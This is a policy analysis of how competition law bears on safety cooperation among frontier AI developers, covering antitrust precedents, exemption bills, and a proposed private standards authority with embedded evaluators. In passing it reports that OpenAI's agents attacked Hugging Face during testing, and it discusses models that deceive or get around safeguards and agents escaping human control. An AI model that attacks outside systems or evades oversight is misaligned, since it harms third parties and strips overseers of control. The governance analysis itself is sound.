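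Such pressure is weaker on foreign companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, that release open-weight models, which anyone can download. They can reach users without an American cloud platform or insurer, and an American body can't expel them because they aren't members. Even if they join later, they can't recall copies of the weights they have already published.

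## Competition law and agreements between rivals

If six rival developers agree that none of them will release a model until it passes the network test, none can gain an advantage by skipping the test. But they have also agreed to limit what their customers can buy, and competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to prevent such agreements.

### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so American courts read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. They have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

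Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se". If rivals fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, a court will usually refuse to hear their reasons, because such agreements rarely help customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of developers who promise not to undercut each other so that they can all afford safety research. A court could treat this as price fixing, however good the developers' motives.

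Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their effects on competition. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue over an agreement between AI companies, so persuading one agency that the agreement is harmless doesn't rule out a suit by another plaintiff. Private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If ten million chatbot subscribers each proved a loss of $20, the companies would owe $600 million.

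### Why safety is a poor defence

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to compete on price. An engineer could not discuss fees until the client had chosen someone for the job, so clients could not compare bids. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that low bidders would cut corners and endanger the public.

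The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It held that the rule of reason concerns only an agreement's effect on competition, so the society could not argue that competition itself was dangerous. The Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The society could still ask for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

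AI developers could defend the network test by showing that it helps buyers compare models. But its main purpose is to protect third parties whose computers a model might attack, and the Court refused to weigh that kind of benefit against a loss of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything, but a company's lawyers could not count on that.

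### Misusing a standards body

Courts are more lenient toward technical standards, as long as competitors don't capture the body that writes them. Two cases involve ASME, the engineering society that writes the Boiler Code, and the NFPA, which writes fire codes.

Boilers need a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. In the early 1970s McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, won over an important customer with a version that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the Boiler Code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME about such delays. ASME referred the letter to the chairman and sent his reply on its own letterhead.

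The reply implied that a delay was dangerous, although a delay can be safe if the device is mounted high enough. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable because its volunteers had appeared to speak for it, even though ASME had gained nothing and had not approved the scheme. The Court also thought liability would make ASME supervise its volunteers better.

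A body that runs the network test would have to decide similar questions, such as whether a start-up's cheaper way of running the test counts. An OpenAI employee should not make those decisions.

The second case concerned plastic pipes for electrical wiring. An NFPA panel had agreed to allow them in the 1981 electrical code, subject to a vote at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel pipe for wiring, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. They spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and travel. The meeting rejected plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390.

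Indian Head, which made the plastic pipe, sued. Allied replied that governments routinely copied the code into law, so it had only been lobbying, which antitrust law generally allows. In 1988 the Supreme Court rejected this defense because the NFPA was a private body whose members included companies with money at stake. Allied was liable even though it had not broken the association's rules on membership and voting.

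The Court also said that private safety standards can help competition if they are based on expert judgement and the procedure keeps companies with a stake in the result from biasing it. The balanced committees and appeals described in "From research finding to written requirement" therefore provide legal protection as well as helping to produce better rules.

### Carmakers that agreed not to be too clean

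Cooperation on safety can also make an industry less safe. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association over smog. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share their patents on pollution controls free of charge. According to the government, they had also agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and to install it only when all of them were ready. Under such an agreement, a company that invented a better device would gain nothing by being first.

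The carmakers had told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers then fitted their own to the 1966 models. They settled the case in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court ruled on the allegations, but it is hard to explain how they fitted the controls a year early if they had already been working as fast as they could.

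The European Commission formally decided a similar case in 2021. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and a bigger tank lets a car use more of it between refills. The Commission found that BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had agreed on tank sizes between 2009 and 2014, and had reassured each other that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel.

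The companies had not fixed prices, and the Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for holding back technology. But it accepted some of their cooperation, such as a common design for the tank's refill opening.

An AI standard could do the same damage if developers treated its minimum requirements as a maximum. If developers agree to stop any model that breaks into 60 of the hundred practice networks, each should remain free to set a stricter limit, such as 40, and they should not discuss with each other whether they will.

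Companies that agree to do more than the law requires can also attract antitrust investigations. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated BMW, Ford, Honda and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to cut emissions further than planned federal rules would require. It dropped the matter a few months later. No one showed that the companies had broken the law, but the episode may make AI developers' lawyers wary of similar agreements.

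### What the laws of 1993 and 2004 protect

Congress has given joint research some protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which expanded a law from 1984, courts must judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. If an illegal project cost a customer $10 million, the customer could normally collect $30 million, but only $10 million if the venture had notified the Justice Department and the FTC. A venture that wins in court may recover its legal fees.

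A 2004 amendment extended these protections to standards bodies whose procedures are open and balanced and provide for due process, appeals and consensus. A closed group of developers would not qualify. The amendment protects only the body itself, so a company whose engineers sit on the committee remains exposed, as Allied Tube was.

Felstead thinks the 1993 law would cover developers that jointly design safety tests or exchange technical benchmarks. But it may not cover informal cooperation, because the key provision refers to people making or carrying out a contract. The law also excludes most agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, so it probably wouldn't protect a promise to delay a release. He suggests an exception for delays that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

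Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a plan before they carry it out. They describe the plan and supply documents, and the department replies with a business review letter, in which it can state that it has no present intention to sue, decline to say, or warn that it would sue. In 2000 the department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats, which is a useful precedent for AI.

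A favourable letter does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and the department can change its position. It cleared an IEEE patent policy in 2015, then issued a much more critical letter under new leadership in 2020. Even so, Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes let developers cooperate more than the debate suggests.

### AI agreements, from safest to riskiest

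**Sharing test methods** carries the least risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, which did not limit what either could sell. The danger is that engineers might discuss more than the tests. A competitor with early access to an unreleased model could learn when it will launch and how good it will be.

**Common incident reports** are also usually defensible, but recent government statements make them legally riskier. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes the Justice Department's position that rivals can be acting together if they share information and expect the same in return, even through a third party. The department also said that an exchange can still be harmful when the data is combined or when only old data is used.

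Passing reports through the Frontier Model Forum reduces the antitrust risk but does not remove it. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about competitors that copy models by collecting their outputs. According to Bloomberg, the companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Leaving out prices, customers and launch dates would also reduce the risk.

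**A common minimum standard** is harder to classify. The network test would keep some models off the market, so a plaintiff could call it a limit on output. But the Boiler Code also kept weak boilers off the market, and one developer's failure on the test would not stop others from selling. If the standard rests on evidence and outsiders can help write it, courts would probably weigh its effects. Penalties for members make the standard more effective but also give a plaintiff more grounds to challenge it.

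**Refusing to deal with non-members** carries more legal risk. In the 1950s the American Gas Association refused its seal of approval to a burner made by Radiant Burners, and the association's member utilities would not supply gas to customers who used it. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the company sue without showing wider harm to competition. The Court became more tolerant in 1985, when it held that courts should generally weigh the effects on competition when a group expels a member, unless the group controls something that competitors need.

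If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to deny cloud computing to any developer that had not joined a standards body, a rejected start-up could have a strong antitrust case, because it might need their services to compete. Each company would face much less legal risk if it decided alone and judged the model's test results instead of the developer's membership. Browser makers did roughly this when they chose separate dates to stop trusting new certificates from Entrust.

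**Jointly slowing development** is riskiest of all, because rivals would be agreeing to offer their customers less.

### Is a joint slowdown legal?

Whether competition law allows an agreement between rivals depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once adequate safeguards are in place.

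If each AI company decides for itself whether to stop work, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract to stop together, a court might rule it illegal outright as a limit on output. As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell all of them when to stop. This would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt its rivals' work. If a statute ordered the companies to stop, obeying it would not break antitrust law.

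A slowdown needs firm promises, inspections and penalties to work, but these also prove that an agreement exists. A looser arrangement carries less legal risk but gives each company less reason to believe that the others are complying.

A judge may soon consider this question. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to slow down together. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed with him. Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued the companies on behalf of subscribers nationwide, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow progress and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies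 asking Congress for an exemption.

The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything, and the Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough on its own. Subscribers would also have to show that they received less than they otherwise would have. But if the companies agreed on a verified slowdown, as Amodei proposed, the difficulty of proving an agreement would largely disappear.

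Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption. Both positions are reasonable if Amodei was talking about a slowdown and Altman about standards and tests.

### Exemption or guidance?

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would exempt some cooperation between AI companies from antitrust law. It covers dangers such as help with biological or cyber weapons, theft by foreign adversaries, and AI that people can no longer control. Companies could share information about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they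 planned to restrict.

To qualify for the exemption, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. A developer that had fallen behind its rivals might find this hard to prove, because a pause would also help it catch up. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall.

The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. It lists Google and several AI safety groups among the supporters, and says the bill explicitly prohibits price fixing and boycotts. In the bill's text, however, that explicit prohibition applies only to the part on sharing information. The part on joint delays relies on the requirement that the companies' purpose be safety. The notices would also be secret,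 so customers might never learn that rivals had agreed to hold back a product.

In the House, Representative Bob Latta had offered a similar exemption in June. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require companies to notify the FTC as well. Senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley, however, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption, according to Huamani.

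Agencies could issue guidance without waiting for Congress. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they considered outdated (American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*). In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines and accepted comments until 21 May (Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026).

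Officials have not sounded eager to help. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted America to be an AI giant without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In September a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed safety cooperation before judging it (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

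The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November whether companies that coordinate a slower rollout need special protection. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One thought a standards body could deal with safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. A third preferred government regulation, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

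One contributor pointed out that the Professional Engineers case may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. This also limits guidance, because an agency can explain how it will use its own powers but cannot give companies a defence that the Supreme Court has rejected. Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports, but a binding joint slowdown would need a statute.

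### Would common rules shut out smaller developers?

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspects that the large developers want protection from competitors. Speaking for himself, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). A Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, attributes a similar view to the administration, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

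The worry arises because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A network test that costs $20 million would take about 0.15% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. There is evidence that uniform rules can favour large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites before and after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated within a week. Most of the overall increase in concentration had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

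Agreements between AI labs could also reduce the competition that now exists. A White House economic official said in March that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" that kept overtaking each other (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)).

Defenders of common rules can answer that most start-ups don't train frontier models. A company that spends $1 billion on training can afford a $20 million test, and a rule that covers only the most capable models would exempt the rest. A shared test could also help a newcomer, since a bank that has never heard of the company could compare its results with Google's. This answer will be weaker if models with dangerous abilities become cheap to build, because a small company could then build one that needs the test. Exempting that company would be hard to justify, since a model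 that breaks into hospital computer systems does the same damage whoever made it. It would be fairer to have the large developers pay for the test and give everyone access to it on equal terms.

Developers of open-weight models object that a rule requiring every developer to monitor its users, or to be able to withdraw a model, would amount to a ban on publishing weights, however harmless the model. Closed developers would have a commercial interest in such a rule, but also a real safety argument for it, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

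A rule about results would be less open to abuse. An open-weight developer could publish any model that stayed below the limit on the network test after testers had removed its safeguards, since users could remove them too. Some open models would still fail because of their capabilities, but none would fail merely because their developers chose to distribute them openly.

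## The proposed standards authority for frontier AI

The plan for a private AI standards authority grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on 14 July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. He wanted the United States to create a body similar to FINRA, which stockbrokers fund and a federal agency supervises. The new body would test the most capable models before the public could use them.

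### Hassabis's design

The body would choose benchmarks, set thresholds on them and update them regularly. Any model that reached the thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer published the weights. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

Benchmarks would catch some models that California's computing threshold may miss, but somebody has to run them before anyone knows whether the rules apply. A developer that runs them itself could test its model half-heartedly and conclude that it falls just short. Hassabis thinks the frontier label would carry significant prestige. That might attract a company that advertises its model as the best in the world, but not one that would rather release its model a month sooner.

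The industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need to attract first-rate researchers and run large-scale tests. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis does not specify who would appoint them or how many seats the big developers would get.

At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests that concern national security. Developers would advise on the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months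 at first.

Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. A private body can't bar models from a national market by itself, so this step would probably need a law. The essay leaves open who would decide that the tests were reliable enough. If the danger became serious, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers, but without a statute, this would carry a high antitrust risk.

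A review before release would come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. The invented network test applies before a developer's own staff use a model, and Hassabis's proposed standards body would need a similar rule.

### Amodei's alternative

A month earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a stronger government role. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified outside organisation would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

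Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company proposal that accompanied the essay, would apply the rules to models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

The two chief executives agree on more than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Amodei would let private organisations do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them, and Hassabis wants tests that models would eventually have to pass. But under Amodei's plan the government could stop a dangerous model as soon as the law took effect, whereas under Hassabis's plan nobody could stop one until the voluntary phase ended.

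Officials could use a government veto against a company they dislike, so Amodei would limit the veto to the four risks and add protection against political favouritism. Anthropic has reason to care about this after its dispute with the Defense Department.

OpenAI's plan was weaker than Amodei's. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, to evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and as the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out, a developer could release a model without the evaluation if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore achieve less if CAISI had fewer staff.

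David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to any new agency. In posts that Fortune (2026) reported, he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the rules would handicap the US against China, which would not adopt them. Fortune countered in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

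The length of the queues would depend on staffing. If six developers each released five models a year and every review took 30 days, examiners would be reviewing two or three models at once on average, and more when rivals released models in the same week. A body with the "substantial" funding Hassabis describes could probably manage this. The objection about China is harder to answer. A rule for the American market would also delay Chinese models there, but not elsewhere.

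### From a federal plan to a private one

The White House seemed interested at first. Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Officials drafted an executive order to create such a body. The order failed to win enough support inside the administration, which had in effect shelved it by the end of the summer, according to *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社.

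李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the proposed authority's delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg also advised Trump against a standards body. The White House accord, which Zuckerberg drafted later in September, does not include one.

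李 reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. Congress was making little progress before the November elections, so the three companies went ahead without a federal supervisor.

The government has its own review process, which is confidential and voluntary for developers. It supports an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its allies asked the president to publish the framework. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell how much a private authority would duplicate the government's process.

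The companies have confirmed little about their plan. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 财联社 reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, confirmed that OpenAI had held several weeks of talks with the other two companies.

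Almost everything else about the proposed body comes from unnamed sources. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the talks began before Amodei publicly called for cooperation on 12 September. On 24 September The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), published by The Next Web, repeated the report but noted that the site had not verified it independently.

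The unnamed sources also mentioned possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June; Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The companies had reportedly not approached everyone on the list. Barnes could face a conflict of interest if the authority had to decide whether METR may audit developers, and so could Christiano if the authority had to judge OpenAI.

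By early December the companies had apparently not announced a launch, a leader or any rules. At least one of them still wants a statute as well. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside each company, limit how far AI may speed up its own development, and slow progress at the frontier.

### What the authority would do

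According to 李, the authority would have four main jobs. The first is to support outside testing before release. This support might mean paying for tests, lending computers or writing a common procedure. A common procedure would probably help most, because outsiders could then compare developers' results.

The authority would also write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, but defining an incident is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody had settled which ones were serious enough to report. The authority could begin with events that are easy to recognise, such as a model reaching any computer outside its test environment, and require reports of them even when they cause no damage.

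Incident reporting would also need a deadline. Anthropic's proposed federal law would give developers 15 days to report a serious incident, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Fifteen days is long enough to prepare a full explanation, but other developers should be warned within hours if AI agents are still operating outside human control.

Another job is to approve auditors, both firms and individuals. This is the most urgent of the four jobs because the White House accord sets a 31 December deadline for hiring auditors. An authority that opens in 2027 will have to judge auditors its founders have already hired. If it rejects one of them, outsiders will have good evidence that it is independent.

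If evaluators only needed approval, a developer could still pick the most lenient one on the list. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposal would forbid financial ties between developers and evaluators, and would have evaluators rated and assigned to companies. The authority could adopt such a system without waiting for Congress.

Finally, the authority would specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made.

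### Making one pledge enforceable

The pledge in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) shows how much work this last job involves. Anthropic promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators based inside the company. The evaluators are to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

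Suppose the authority wanted to make this pledge a rule for all its members. The numbers below are invented, except those with a named source.

The authority would first have to replace the word "employee-like", because a chief scientist sees nearly everything while a salesperson sees very little of the research. The rule could list what evaluators may examine, such as training logs, the results of every safety test, models that only staff use, and internal messages about incidents. It could also let them interview engineers without a manager in the room. "Ongoing" should mean from the first day of training, not from a month before release.

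The rule needs a threshold for which developers it covers, and the authority could choose between Hassabis's benchmarks and Anthropic's limits on computing power and money. The rule also needs a threshold for a breach. If developers had to grant 95% of the evaluators' requests within two working days, a developer that received 200 requests in a year could still refuse the ten most important ones. The rule should therefore name some records that a developer may never withhold, such as the logs of the network test, and apply the percentage only to requests for other records.

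Evaluators and the developer could both keep a time-stamped copy of every request and answer as evidence. But evaluators cannot request the log of a failed network test if they don't know that the developer ran it. They could look for missing runs by comparing the developer's list of tests with its records of computer use, much as accountants compare a company's books with its bank statements.

The authority must also choose the inspectors. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but government bank supervisors have a legal right to see records, and the bank cannot replace them. Evaluators whom a developer chooses and can dismiss are in a much weaker position. The authority could assign and pay the teams itself, as in the Gujarat experiment, and move them every two years so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. If evaluators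 and a developer disagreed about whether a refusal broke the rule, someone else would have to decide, because the evaluators would be witnesses.

The authority could require each developer to deposit $200 million when it joins, so that it could collect fines even from a member that would rather resign than pay. Anthropic wants legal fines to rise with revenue and repeated breaches. Following that approach, the authority might fine a developer 0.1% of annual revenue for a first serious breach and 1% for a third. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue, those fines would be about $13 million and $130 million. Even the larger fine is less than the $200 million that a two-week delay cost in the earlier example, so a developer in a close race might choose to pay it rather than delay. American courts may also refuse to enforce a contract penalty that is far larger than the harm, which limits how large the fines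 could be. Publishing each breach would also be a useful penalty, since customers and state attorneys general could act on it.

Members need a way to appeal fines. The authority could appoint a panel of three people with no ties to any developer and give them 30 days to decide. The fine could wait for their decision, but the evaluators should see the disputed records immediately, because a new model might be in use within a month. Unlike FINRA, a private authority would have no public agency overseeing it, so the losing side could challenge the decision only in court or before an arbitrator named in the membership contract.

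### What remains unsettled

Many of these decisions depend on more basic ones that the founders have not announced.

| Question | Hassabis's proposal | Amodei's proposal | Reported private plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises? | The federal government | The federal government | Nobody outside the industry |
| Whom do the rules cover? | Developers whose models reach benchmark thresholds | Large developers above a computing threshold | The authority would set the criteria |
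| Who tests? | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | A government agency or authorised private organisations | Undecided |
| Who can stop a release? | Nobody at first, but models would later have to pass | The government | Not announced |

The largest gap in the proposal is the authority's enforcement powers, which Stan notes nobody has set out. Without any, it will be only a standards body, and with three members it could hardly expel one without undermining itself. A purely private authority would have one legal advantage over FINRA. It would not exercise government power, so its opponents could not easily claim that the Constitution requires a public official to control it.

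Membership is also undecided. According to 李, the working group doesn't expect the first evaluations to include Meta or many open-source developers, although they could be included later if they develop stronger models. The rules might therefore apply at first only to the companies that asked for them. The authority would also choose the benchmarks that determine when a competitor has to join. The founders would know roughly how well their rivals' models perform, so they could set the threshold to hurt a particular rival. This would be harder if outsiders helped choose the benchmarks.

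The working group is still debating whether the authority should test models itself. 李 reports that some members doubt CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more. An authority with its own laboratory could keep its tests secret and run them the same way for everyone. But it would then be grading its three founders' models. It could partly avoid this conflict of interest by approving independent testers instead.

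If the authority does run tests, it will have to divide the work with CAISI. Two sets of tests could catch more dangers than one, but they could also disagree, and a developer would quote the result it preferred. One solution is for CAISI to handle tests that need classified information and for the authority to handle the rest. Another is to count a model as failing if it fails either set.

### Secrets, allies and measurement

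Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations when a federally supervised body still seemed likely, raised several problems besides money, including national security. Testing a frontier model, unlike inspecting a stockbroker, might produce information that is itself a national security asset, such as a new way to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every developer's models would also be an attractive target for spies.

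They recommend agreeing on three levels of disclosure before the first dangerous finding. In the network test, the public might learn that a model had failed, the developer would learn which networks it had entered, and only officials with security clearances would see the details of a new attack. A small group from the intelligence agencies could tell the test designers about current threats without writing the tests. An authority with no government partner would find this difficult, because a private body cannot classify information or issue clearances.

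Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist standards from an American body that American companies pay for. They also think the public will distrust a body that studies only the dangers that worry companies and security agencies, and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They therefore want seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protected funding for assessments of people's rights. These changes would make the body more representative, but slower if every member had to agree on everything. A separate committee for social effects would let the network test go ahead while the debate about jobs continued.

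Access is another problem, because a body that sees only released models will miss the unreleased ones that developers' staff already use. The guaranteed access that Nguyen and colleagues propose would therefore cover internal models too. The rule on embedded evaluators could provide that access.

Nguyen and colleagues are also sceptical about the tests. Benchmarks and certificates soon go out of date, and evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. They would therefore certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a particular model, and present early results as provisional. Labelling results as provisional is a good idea, but certifying procedures alone would repeat the main weakness of ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no limit on risk. The authority could certify the procedures and also set a limit on the network test, which would be run again after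 each major change.

None of this helps much if developers can ignore the result. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) discusses an earlier version of the idea, which AI executives presented to G7 leaders in June. The article argues that a voluntary standard is "only a suggestion" and recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable.

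Brookings offers two precedents from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, can blacklist countries that ignore its standards. The Basel Committee writes rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators enforce them. Governments, central banks and regulators run these bodies. The precedents are good evidence that common standards can have force when public authorities back them, but the three companies have reportedly left out that backing.

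### Critics and replies

The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to these companies writing them. 财联社 cites an OECD warning that high fixed costs and scarce computing power already make it hard to enter the AI market, and analysts' concern that compliance costs could make it harder.

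Hassabis's design addresses the concern about cost fairly well, since it exempts everyone below the frontier. It is less effective at addressing Gomez's concern about who writes the rules. Hassabis promised open-source developers a place on the board, but three large companies are reportedly designing the authority by themselves. They could better address Gomez's concern by publishing a draft charter and letting Cohere and others amend it before the launch.

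In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition pushes companies towards danger, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Bill Gates has also called self-regulation insufficient, according to Stan.

Amodei replies that good conduct can spread through competition too. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. Amodei writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This probably works for practices that engineers admire and that require little sacrifice, but it did not protect Anthropic's own promise to pause.

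李 reports a more cynical view from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum. The person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The Forum already promotes common safety practices, so the founders need to explain why a second body would achieve more. Real powers to inspect and punish would be a convincing reason.

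Supporters of a private body still see a role for government. According to Brookings, Sam Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", and Amodei continues to ask for a law. A private authority could start work while Congress is deadlocked, and legislators could later copy its tests, its definition of an incident and its list of approved auditors. But legislators could also cite the authority as a reason to do nothing. The founders could weaken that excuse by stating in the charter that the authority will accept a federal supervisor as soon as Congress creates one.
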